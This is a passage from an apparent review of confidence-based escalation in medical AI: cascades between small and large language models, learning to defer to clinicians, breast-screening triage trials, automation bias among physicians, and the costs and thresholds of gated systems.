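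The two rules are less independent than they look because confidence and uncertainty both come from the same Yes/No score. Two patients with the same score are therefore always handled the same way. The standard deviation mainly measures how precisely 100 calibration questions determine the curve at that score. A larger calibration set would reduce the standard deviation at every score, so fewer cases would reach the expert at the same threshold, even though the cases would be no easier.

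The medical results were weak. The researchers paired Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and measured the accuracy gained per unit of extra computing, relative to using the larger model for every question. Sending a random share of questions to the larger model would score zero. On easy school science questions, the best of eight checking methods scored +118%. The best score was +5.6% on MedQA and +2.6% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The standard errors were 9.7 and 9.0 points, so neither medical result is distinguishable from zero. The system passed questions on at random, with a probability that depended on confidence, and a fixed threshold might do better.

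They also simulated a system that adjusts its thresholds during use to minimise

risk = P(wrong answer) + λc × computing cost + λa × P(case goes to the expert)

The penalty for an expert's review, λa, is set to 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for a wrong answer. If we ignore computing and assume the expert is always right, a case should go to the expert when the chance of a model error exceeds 10%. If the expert errs on 5% of such cases, the threshold rises to 15%.

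Over 1,000 questions, the cascade accumulated less risk than either model alone on MedMCQA, but its advantage on MedQA was unclear. No clinician took part. The dataset's answer key stood in for the expert, and the system received it only for cases it had escalated, so it got no feedback on the answers it accepted. The conference version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025), adds a general-knowledge test and reports that the cascade beats single models in most cases.

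### Sending a case straight to a person

Step 3 lets the small model bypass the larger one. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) tested whether this shortcut is worthwhile in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*. Their version uses one confidence score with two thresholds. If these were 0.40 and 0.80, the system would accept an answer with a confidence of 0.90, pass one with 0.62 to the larger model and send one with 0.30 directly to a person. The shortcut works only if small and large models tend to have difficulty with the same questions. In their tests, the small models could predict some of the large models' abstentions.

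Their worked example can be applied to a hospital. Suppose a large model would hand 300 of 1,000 cases to a clinician. The small model sends 75 cases straight to the clinician, including 60 that the large model would have handed over anyway and 15 that it would have answered. If the large model costs ten times as much as the small one, computing costs fall by 6.75%, and the clinician gets 315 cases instead of 300.

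This saves five large-model calls for each extra case the clinician reads, which is a poor trade if a specialist's review costs far more than five calls. But the 60 cases reach the clinician sooner, and the clinician may correct some errors among the other 15.

Across six benchmarks, early abstention cut computing costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, while cases sent to a person rose by 4.1%. The combined loss, which weighs all three, fell by 2.2%. On MedMCQA, the only medical benchmark, the loss fell by 1.9% on average but rose slightly for four of the 16 pairs of models. It fell by 3.7% to 5.7% for the four pairs ending in the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

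Zellinger and colleagues found the benefit mostly where computing is expensive and abstention carries little penalty. A hospital short of specialists can spare computing more easily than specialists' time, so it would usually do better to try the larger model before escalating.

### Learning to defer

Both cascades charge the same price for every case they send to a person. Learning to defer, the method from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in the first section, also considers how likely the person is to be right. Ideally, the training data include each patient's true diagnosis and the one the clinician made. The system then learns to hand over a case when

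P(clinician wrong) + cost of the clinician's time < P(model wrong)

Two invented patients show how this differs from an ordinary gate that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.80. The example does not account for time.

| | Model right | Clinician right | Ordinary gate | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient D | 70% | 60% | Escalates | Keeps |
| Patient E | 85% | 97% | Keeps | Escalates |

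The ordinary gate makes the worse choice for both patients. The data is difficult to get because few medical datasets record what individual clinicians thought before anyone knew the answer.

The 2022 medical version by Liu and colleagues ran into this problem. A weight in the training objective sets how readily their network defers. They had no clinicians' diagnoses to train on, so they gave every deferral the same penalty. In effect, the network learned when the model is unreliable but not when a doctor is better. In calculating their overall score, they also assumed that experts diagnose every deferred patient correctly.

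The system could still isolate a fairly safe group of cases. At its most cautious settings, it diagnosed 18% to 30% of the chest x-rays in the test for fluid around the lungs without deferring, and was right on 99.0% to 99.7% of them. The researchers suggest that, given several experts' diagnoses per patient, a later version could defer only when the experts are less uncertain than the model. The two language-model cascades of 2025 instead used a fixed penalty for each handover.

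### Breast screening

The largest body of clinical evidence on sharing cases between AI and people comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements (arbitration). A recall is an invitation to return for further tests. Here, a gate controls how many radiologists read each mammogram.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations. Most of the studies were simulations on past images. Five studies, led by Dahlblom, Yala, Lauritzen, Leibig and Lång, used AI for triage. Lång's study, MASAI, is a randomised trial in Sweden. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result with AI first, then the result for ordinary reading.

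| Study | What the AI score determines | Cancers found | Recalls | Change in reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlblom | Clears low scores; two radiologists read the rest | 121 / 127 | 415 / 532 | −49% |
| Yala | Clears low scores; one radiologist reads the rest | 172 / 173 | 1,707 / 1,897 | −19% |
| Lauritzen | Clears low scores, recalls the very highest; two radiologists read the rest | 779 / 791 | 2,357 / 2,898 | −63% |
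| Leibig | Clears confident normals, recalls confident abnormals; one radiologist reads the rest | 2,508 / 2,439 | 7,071 / 7,723 | −63% |
| MASAI | One radiologist reads most images; two read those with the highest scores | 244 / 203 | 861 / 817 | −44% |

For Yala, Lauritzen and Leibig, the last column is the share of examinations that the AI dismissed. In the pooled results, the triage workflows found about as many cancers as ordinary reading (risk ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), with 11% fewer recalls (4% to 18%). Sossavi and colleagues report that the workflows reduced reads by 44% to 70%, a range that excludes Yala's 19%.

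The pooled result combines designs that affect cancer detection differently. If AI only clears images, it can't find a cancer that the radiologists missed, so it can at best match them. Dahlblom's simulation detected six fewer cancers, a statistically significant drop (P = 0.03). In MASAI, radiologists read every image with some AI support and found 41 more cancers than were found in a control group of almost the same size.

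Most of these gates respond to cancer risk. MASAI gives the most human attention to the images with the highest scores, including those the AI is surest about. Dahlblom's and Yala's gates clear low-scoring images and leave the rest, certain or not, to radiologists. Lauritzen's and Leibig's gates decide at both ends of the score scale and leave the middle to people. Because a model answering a yes/no question is most uncertain in the middle of its scale, these are in effect uncertainty gates, though only Leibig's study describes its gate that way. Sossavi and colleagues also cite a later simulation of Leibig's approach on nearly 1.9 million examinations, in which detection rose by 8.3% and workload fell by 84%.

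Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI on every image halved the initial reads, but extra arbitrations offset some of that gain. Arbitrations rose by 270% in one large study and 305% in another because the AI and the remaining radiologist often disagreed.

### GEMINI's 17 workflows

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women that used AI in a working screening service in Aberdeen. Two radiologists read every mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they did not recall a woman but the AI would have, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the suspicious areas outlined.

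That extra review was done live, and the researchers used the stored AI results to simulate 16 other workflows: five triage workflows, one stricter version of the extra review, and ten combinations. In the plain "triage" workflows, the AI replaces the second radiologist when it agrees with the first about whether a recall is necessary. In the "triage negatives" workflows, it does so only when both decide against a recall. The table compares four of the 17 workflows with ordinary double reading, which found 106 cancers.

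| Workflow | Cancers | Recalls | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review (live) | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Triage negatives | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both together (primary workflow) | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |
| Triage, strictest cut-off | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |

The 31% saving assumes that one person does each extra review. Two or three readers actually did each one, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%. The results also exclude about 10% of examinations, which the AI was not designed to read.

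None of the 17 workflows uses uncertainty to decide when to escalate. The AI turns its cancer score into a yes or no at a preset cut-off, and the next step depends on that answer and on whether the radiologists agree. Disagreement between a person and a model is still a useful signal, partly because the two have different information. The senior readers dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 flagged examinations, and more than half of those dismissals were because earlier mammograms, which the AI had not seen, showed no notable change.

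Finding each additional cancer took about 122 extra reviews, but 63% of these reviews lasted no more than 30 seconds, compared with an average of 59 seconds for an ordinary read. Four of the 11 additional cancers had already been through arbitration without a recall. The AI's outlines may have led the senior readers to a different decision, though a fresh look by different people could also have done so.

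### AI that decides only when it is confident

Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested an explicit uncertainty gate on 41,469 past mammograms. According to the publisher's announcement, RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the AI estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of its prediction. It cleared or recalled a woman only when that uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the mean cancer probability in the most suspicious region. Entropy for a yes/no question is highest at a probability of one half, so this gate works much like one that escalates cases with probabilities between two cut-offs.

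The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI was certain about 38% of examinations, so with the gate, radiologists would have read only the other 62%. Screening would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, with almost the same number of recalls. The AI's AUROC for cancer was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not, so the gate separated easier images from harder ones.

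The AI still confidently missed one cancer that the radiologists had caught, an early-stage tumour in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also judged her mammogram normal, and she was recalled only because the second disagreed. The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so radiologists would see a different mix of patients than they do now. The AI alone would have made about 19% of the recall decisions, and RSNA reports that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures would probably differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each image.

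The same idea saved much less work on prostate MRI. Fransen and colleagues ran 15 versions of a model on 1,612 scans and left the decision to the AI when the versions agreed closely. They aimed to keep the radiologists' sensitivity while letting specificity fall by up to 10 percentage points. The AI could then take over 20% of scans at one hospital and 10% at another, but the saving at the third, where the radiologists were the most accurate, was not significant. With a 5-point limit, no hospital had a significant saving. The 10-point limit means more men without significant cancer may have biopsies. Each hospital also needed its own threshold, and in a separate analysis the best cut-offs on the spread of the 15 predictions ranged from 0.037 to 0.094.

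### A confidence-based system in routine use

A system with some of these features has run in Germany's screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, tags an examination "normal" when it looks highly unsuspicious, and leaves others untagged. For a third group, the highly suspicious examinations, it shows an alert and marks the suspicious area only if the radiologist has judged the images and seen nothing wrong.

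Two radiologists still read every examination, and the software doesn't decide any case itself, so this is universal review with confidence information added. The tag mostly affected reading time, which averaged 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for the others.

Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. They chose for each examination whether to use it, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. Of those women, 204 had cancer, though the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

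Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared the normal-tagged examinations, 56.7% of the total, without any human reading. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. This would be a real gate, but the study only calculated its effects. De Vries and colleagues list other places where screening AI is in routine use, including clinics in the United States and Hungary, and the Danish capital region. In Denmark, reading work fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%.

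### What to show the clinician

The system can send a clinician an escalated case with only a flag, with the prediction set, or with the model's preferred answer. Clinicians who see the preferred answer only on escalated cases see it when it is more likely to be wrong, because the gate selects for those cases. In the 551 hospital cases, 17.6% of the escalated diagnoses were wrong, compared with 1.1% of the retained ones.

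Wrong advice does sway doctors. Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All could consult diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases. The patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, but the AI suggested ALS and cited a test result that the physicians had never received.

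The physicians with flawed advice named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Only half of their cases contained errors, so if the whole loss came from those cases, accuracy in them fell by about 37 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better unaided. A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bihorac also describes, made that comparison. Among 457 US clinicians assessing patients with acute respiratory failure, biased AI predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points compared with working unaided, and showing the clinicians which parts of the x-ray the model had used barely helped.

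Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. GEMINI's senior readers, by contrast, rejected 96% of the AI's recall suggestions. They knew that two colleagues had already read each image without recalling the woman, and they could check earlier mammograms. Without several years of follow-up, no one knows how many of those rejections were mistakes.

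A prediction set can list several labels, so it commits the clinician less to one answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how people use such sets. Some make their own judgement and check whether it is in the set, while others consider only the labels listed. Clinicians in one interview study used sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. In an image-labelling experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. But requiring this guarantees an error whenever the set omits the true answer.

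Sets also omit the probabilities. "Clot or pneumonia" looks the same whether the model's figures are 0.62 and 0.30 or 0.31 and 0.30. The 95% coverage is an average over all patients and may not hold for the escalated ones, but a clinician can easily take it as a statement about this patient. Hullman and colleagues give a formula for someone who does so, in which the person divides 95% among the listed diagnoses in proportion to their earlier beliefs and leaves 5% for everything else. Suppose a doctor assessing chest pain gives a strained muscle a probability of 0.5, a clot 0.3 and pneumonia 0.2. After seeing the set, the doctor would put the clot at 0.57, pneumonia at 0.38 and the strained muscle at 0.05. That would be a mistake if the doctor suspected a strain because the patient had moved furniture the day before, a fact missing from the model's input.

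Even a bare flag can influence the radiologist. In the German study, radiologists using the software found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations it had tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Those working without it found cancer in 25 of the 107,164 examinations that would have received the same tag, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made radiologists less careful. But the cancer counts are small, and radiologists may have chosen not to use the software for images that worried them.

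A common suggestion is that clinicians record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, as the German system has them do with its alerts. The evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues that Bihorac cites, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomised 70 clinicians to work with an AI that gave either the first or the second opinion. Reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

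The order did affect how much the AI agreed with the clinician. In an analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI listed all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A system that asks clinicians for their opinion first should therefore keep that opinion from the model until the model has answered, because a clinician may otherwise mistake a repetition of their own opinion for an independent one.

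## When a gated system beats running the strong model on every case

A hospital with a good second stage could drop the gate and run that stage on every case. Hospitals rarely have enough clinicians to do this, but if the second stage is a larger or slower language model (the strong model, from here on), it only takes more money and time. A gated system therefore needs an advantage over running the strong model on every case, as well as over using the first-pass model alone.

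### What the gate saves

A gated system costs c₁ + e × c₂ per case, where c₁ is the cost of the first pass, c₂ is the cost of the strong model and e is the escalation rate. It is cheaper than running the strong model on every case only if e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first pass costs 1 unit and the strong model costs 20, the escalation rate must be below 95%.

A very poor first model can eliminate the saving even when it is cheap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade for judging AI-written answers whose first model did little better than chance. Because the model's confidence scores were well calibrated, they were rarely high enough for the gate to accept its answers, and 92.3% to 100% of them were escalated. If the first model cost 1 unit per case and the strong model 20, such a system would cost between 3% less and 5% more than the strong model alone.

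### How many errors it makes

The error rate of a gated system depends on both models' accuracy and on which cases the gate picks. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, prove an identity that separates the two:

error rate = (1 − e) × E₁ + e × E₂ + Cov(D, err₂) − Cov(D, err₁)

E₁ and E₂ are the error rates of the first model and the strong model over all cases. The first two terms give the error rate of a gate that picks cases at random. The other two are the covariances of each model's errors with D, which is 1 for an escalated case and 0 for a retained one. Each covariance is the share of all cases that the gate escalates and that model gets wrong, minus the share that random escalation would produce. Escalating many of the first model's errors lowers the system's error rate, but escalating cases that the strong model also gets wrong raises it.

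Suppose that on 1,000 cases the first model would make 150 errors at 1 unit per case, and the strong model would make 80 errors at 20 units per case. The gate escalates 300 cases, including 110 that the first model got wrong, and the strong model gets 65 of the 300 wrong. The system then makes 105 errors, 40 on retained cases and 65 on escalated ones.

| | First model alone | Gated system | Strong model alone |
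|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 150 | 105 | 80 |
| Cost per case (units) | 1 | 7 | 20 |

A gate that picked 300 cases at random would leave 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 80 = 129 errors. It would escalate only 45 of the first model's errors, while the real gate escalates 110, so 65 fewer of those errors remain. But the strong model makes 65 errors on the cases the real gate escalates, compared with 24 on a random 300, which adds 41 errors. The total is 129 − 65 + 41 = 105. Nearly two-thirds of the benefit of escalating more of the first model's errors is lost because the same cases are hard for the strong model.

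Zellinger and Thomson define the price of error as the amount an operator would pay to avoid one wrong answer. Compared with the strong model alone, the gated system saves 13 units per case, or 13,000 in total, but makes 25 more errors, so it is the better choice only if the price of error is below 13,000 / 25 = 520 units. Compared with the first model alone, it costs 6,000 more units and makes 45 fewer errors, or 133 units per error avoided. Gating is therefore the best of the three options when the price of error is between 133 and 520 units. Below that range the first model alone is best, and above it the strong model alone is best.

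On the 700 retained cases, the first model makes 40 errors and the strong model would have made 15. This difference accounts for all 25 of the gated system's extra errors, because escalated cases get the strong model's answer either way. A gated system can match the strong model's accuracy only if the first model is at least as accurate as the strong one on the retained cases. A hospital can check this by running both models on a sample of retained cases with known diagnoses.

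### Finding an error and fixing it

Escalation improves an answer only if the first model is wrong and the strong model is right. The totals in the example do not show how often that happens, but the 300 escalated cases might divide like this:

| | Strong model right | Strong model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 185 | 5 |
| First model wrong | 50 | 60 |

The gate escalates 110 of 150 errors, a sensitivity of 73%. But escalation fixes only 50 of those errors, and it makes 5 correct answers wrong. The other 245 escalations change nothing.

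The AUROCs in the section on uncertainty signals measure how well a signal finds the first model's errors, not how well it finds those the stronger model would correct. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) measured both on the same data. The study paired Google's Gemma-3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters on 250 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using semantic entropy over ten runs of the small model as the signal. The signal predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted cases where the small model was wrong and the large one right with an AUROC of only 0.734. On a second sample of 150 problems, the figures were 0.863 and 0.648.

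The difference comes from problems that neither model can solve, which made up 42.8% of the first sample. The small model's answers vary on these just as they do on problems that the large model could solve, so the signal can't separate the two groups well. The published rates imply that the gate escalated about 141 of the 250 problems (56%). The large model corrected about 45 of the 50 it could have corrected in the whole sample. On about 77 others, both models were wrong. The small model had already solved the remaining 19, and the large model got 6 of those wrong.

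The gated system was right on 52.8% of the problems, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone. The small model had solved 22 problems that the large one got wrong, and the gate kept the small model's answer on about 16 of them. A gated system can therefore be more accurate than its large model alone if the two models make different mistakes.

Medical results also suggest that escalation has limits. In the GPT-6 Sol test described earlier, longer reasoning could have corrected only a minority of the low-confidence errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine, where AI models graded answers against lists of criteria. Cascades that matched the best single model cost less than half as much on most test sets, but they added little accuracy. The second model tended to make mistakes on the same items as the first.

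### Misleading tests of a signal

Pishehvar and colleagues also show that a signal can score well and still be useless. In an earlier experiment with artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A rule that multiplied the number of digits in a problem by the number of operations scored 0.839 and 0.830 without using a language model. The ten runs per problem used for entropy had therefore added nothing beyond this simple rule. On GSM8K, entropy did add something, since a comparable measure of difficulty, the number of steps in the worked solution, scored only 0.649.

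A hospital could run the same check with, for example, the patient's age and number of existing conditions. If these factors select the same cases as the model's uncertainty does, the hospital does not need to pay for the uncertainty signal.

A second check is how much any gate could gain. Even a perfect gate beats the strong model only on cases that the first model gets right and the strong one gets wrong, so the share of these cases is the most it could add to the strong model's accuracy. That share was 8.8% on the GSM8K problems but only 2.1% on the arithmetic ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, there were no such cases in a small preliminary test, and both models were wrong on 72% of the questions. Neither model could supply the facts, so the remedy would have been to look them up. Similarly, when a patient's record lacks the decisive test result, ordering the test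 would help more than asking another model.

The researchers also tried a signal that uses less compute and needs no repeated runs. It finds similar past questions and uses both models' recorded results on them. It predicted whether the large model would succeed with an AUROC of 0.908 on artificial arithmetic but only 0.518 on GSM8K, which is close to guessing. The researchers had predicted this drop. Similar-looking arithmetic problems are equally difficult, whereas the wording of a GSM8K problem is a poor guide to its difficulty. Clinical notes may well resemble GSM8K, since two patients with nearly identical complaints can be very different in how hard they are to diagnose.

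Finally, the gated system's accuracy gain on GSM8K did not come with a saving. Pishehvar and colleagues assumed that the large model cost 12 times as much per run as the small one, in line with its size. Ten small runs on every problem plus a 56% escalation rate then cost 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units, 39% more than using the large model every time. With five runs, the signal was about as good, and the system got 52.0% right at a cost of 11.6 units, just under the large model's 12. With three runs, the signal was noticeably worse. The number of runs can therefore decide whether a gated system is worth having. Pishehvar and colleagues at first overlooked this because they counted all the small runs on a problem as one unit.

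### Why a third model adds little

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, expresses the value of a signal through two AUROCs. For a two-model cascade,

average gain = A₁(1 − A₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − A₂(1 − A₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

The gain is the improvement in accuracy over escalating the same number of cases at random, averaged over all escalation rates. A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies of the first model and the strong model. AUROC₁ and AUROC₂ measure how well the first model's uncertainty separates errors from correct answers for the first model and the strong model, respectively. The two terms are the covariances in Zellinger and Thomson's identity, averaged over every possible threshold.

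In the 1,000-case example, where the accuracies are 85% and 92%, the average gain is 3.1 percentage points if AUROC₁ is 0.80 and AUROC₂ is 0.60. If AUROC₂ is also 0.80, the gain falls to 1.6 points, even though the signal finds the first model's errors just as well. A signal that mostly reflects how hard a case is for any model has a high AUROC₂, so the gain is smaller than one would expect from AUROC₁ alone.

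Real signals differ a lot in this respect. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, a signal based on average token entropy had AUROCs of 0.797 and 0.684 and gained 2.3 points over random escalation. On difficult mathematics questions, a signal that combined several token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.678 and 0.660 and gained only 0.4 points.

Bouchard also derives a condition for the best thresholds in a cascade of any length. For cases exactly at a threshold, the expected gain in accuracy divided by the expected further cost must be the same at every threshold. Suppose escalating cases at the first threshold gains 4 percentage points of accuracy for 10 units of cost, while escalating cases at the second gains 1 point for the same cost. Escalating more cases at the first threshold and fewer at the second would then raise accuracy at the same total cost.

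With two models there is only one threshold. If the operator knows the price of error, the condition becomes a rule to escalate when

[P(strong model right) − P(first model right)] × price of error > c₂

If an error costs 400 units and running the strong model costs 20, the system should escalate when the strong model's chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points higher than the weaker model's. This is the learning-to-defer rule from the previous section, with the strong model in place of the clinician.

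Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models, using nine signals, on five benchmarks that covered mathematics, general knowledge, factual recall and programming. On average, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. Some longer cascades did worse because their thresholds fitted the calibration questions too closely. But even when Bouchard eliminated this loss by choosing and testing the cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

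Bouchard also replaced the real signals, which had an AUROC₁ of 0.63 to 0.80, with simulated ones that had an AUROC₁ of 0.9. A third model then added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. This benefit disappeared when the simulated signals also reflected how difficult a question was for the other models, even though AUROC₁ was still 0.9. A hospital planning to use a small, a medium and a large model in sequence can therefore probably drop one. The result does not apply when the last stage is a clinician, because a clinician can examine the patient and has information that none of the models has.

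The gains from adding a second model were measured at tiny fixed budgets. The most accurate model on each benchmark cost at most $0.0014 per question. A hospital that can afford that doesn't need a cascade to stay within budget, so the relevant comparison for a hospital is between the cascade and running the strong model on every case.

### The argument for skipping the gate

Zellinger and Thomson compare systems by their total cost in dollars. They add the computing cost, the price of an error times the error rate, and a price for each minute of waiting, then pick the system with the lowest total.

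They estimate the cost of a diagnostic error from malpractice data. The average payout is about $500,000. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two-thirds of lawsuits stem from a real error. One error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so the average cost per error is $500,000 / 1,500, or $333. Elsewhere they round this up to about $1,000, and they use $100 to $1,000 as the plausible range.

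They then tested three cascades on the hardest questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. All three escalated to Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. With no cost assigned to waiting, Qwen3 alone generally did better than the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10. Since a diagnostic error costs thousands of times that, they suggest that avoiding cascades may be better in diagnosis.

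Current prices favor gating for ordinary text cases. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna, a small model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The larger GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same prices for Fable 5.2. The models that Zellinger and Thomson tested in June 2025 cost at most $3 and $8, so a gate can now save more money.

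But the amounts are still small. Suppose a case takes 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Luna costs $0.0015 per case and Astra $0.12. With a 30% escalation rate, the gated system costs about $0.04 per case and saves about $0.08. At $333 per error, one extra error in roughly 4,000 cases cancels the saving. The system in the worked example made 25 extra errors in 1,000 cases. For it to break even, each Astra run would have to cost about $12.80, the price of 320,000 output tokens.

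Costs measured on hospital cases are similar. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models, and the best one cost roughly $0.15 per case. GPT-5 Mini came within 5% of its diagnostic performance for about $0.02. Even if a gate saved the full $0.13 on every case, one extra error in about 2,600 cases would outweigh the savings. A higher price also doesn't guarantee a stronger model. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest token price of the ten and the worst results on two of the scores.

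### How far the argument holds

The experiments are a weak basis for advice about diagnosis. Each cascade was tested on only 250 math questions, and all of them used the same strong model, Qwen3, which was unusually cheap. It cost less per token than any of the three first models, although it generated more tokens per question because it is a reasoning model. The potential savings would have been larger if the strong model had cost twenty times as much as the first model.

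One cascade, with Llama 3.1 405B as its first model, also beat Qwen3 alone in most of the scenarios, including some with a price of error as high as $10,000. Computing costs hardly matter at that price, so the cascade must have been at least about as accurate as Qwen3. Llama 3.1 405B was not a strong model by itself, and did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. But it was better at judging whether its own answers were right, so it escalated more of its errors. Zellinger and Thomson caution that Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have made its self-assessment look better than it was. They expect the effect to be small because the grader was given the correct answer.

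So the choice of first model matters more than the general advice suggests, and a hospital should look for one whose uncertainty is a good indicator of its errors, even if it makes more of them. The GSM8K result also supports this. In both cases, however, the gated system was the better choice because it was at least as accurate as the strong model, and no comparable result exists for patient records. ConfAgents' gate cut the time per question by two-thirds, but the system appeared to lose 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, or 8 extra errors per 1,000 questions.

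The $333 estimate is also doubtful because malpractice payouts are a poor measure of harm. Most patients whose doctors make a mistake never sue, and the calculation leaves out their suffering and further treatment. It also assigns the same dollar value to a missed heart attack and a misnamed rash. The estimate assumes that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong; if five were, the same method would give $67. But these doubts don't justify the gate for ordinary text cases. Even at $67 per error, one extra error in about 800 cases would cancel the saving, and an estimate that included the harm to patients would probably be far higher than $333.

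Waiting time is a better argument for gating. When Zellinger and Thomson priced waiting at $0.50 a minute, the error price above which Qwen3 alone was better rose from $0.10 to $10. At $10 a minute it rose to $1,000, which is more than they estimate a diagnostic error costs. By their figures, a cascade can therefore be the right choice if a highly paid specialist sits idle until the answer arrives. Clinics rarely work that way. If the system can process the record before the appointment, an extra minute costs almost nothing. In an emergency a minute may matter a great deal, but an escalated case waits for both models, so the gate delays the patients whose diagnosis is uncertain.

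Hospitals that keep records on their own servers can't buy more computing whenever they need it, so the strong model may not be able to handle every case. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day and the server has time for 350 runs of the strong model, with the same two models as in the worked example. The first pass takes as much computing as 50 strong runs, which leaves enough for the 300 escalated cases. The gated system makes 105 errors. Sending as many randomly chosen cases as possible to the strong model, and the rest to the first model, would produce about 128. The gate is therefore worthwhile here, at least until the hospital can buy a larger server.

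The calculation changes most when the second stage is human. The inpatient study estimated the cost of having a panel of experts review a case, using salaries in Nigeria and South Africa. Its upper estimate was about 4,000 times the cost of the cheapest model, which was about $0.01 per case, so a panel review cost roughly $40. If such a panel replaced the strong model in the worked example and made the same errors, gating would save about $28,000 per 1,000 cases but add 25 errors. Reviewing every case would therefore cost an extra $1,120 for each error avoided. Gating would be worthwhile if avoiding an error were worth $333, but not if it were worth $2,000.

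For a hospital that pays for computing by the token, this suggests running the strong model first on every case and using a gate only to decide which cases a clinician sees. At $0.12 per run, measuring agreement across five runs would cost $0.60, far less than a $40 review.

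## Setting the threshold: errors, workload and waiting time

A gate that escalates uncertain cases to a clinician needs a threshold for how uncertain a case must be. A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors among the cases that aren't escalated but takes more of the reviewers' time. A hospital can base the threshold on costs, a limit on errors, or the number of cases its staff can handle. These methods usually give different thresholds, so the hospital has to know which of the three matters most.

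### Weighing a review against an error

Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper on machines that reject unclear characters, is to escalate a case when the expected harm from accepting the answer exceeds the cost of a review. Let p be the probability that the first-pass answer is right, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review that is always right. The system should accept the answer when

(1 − p) × L ≤ c

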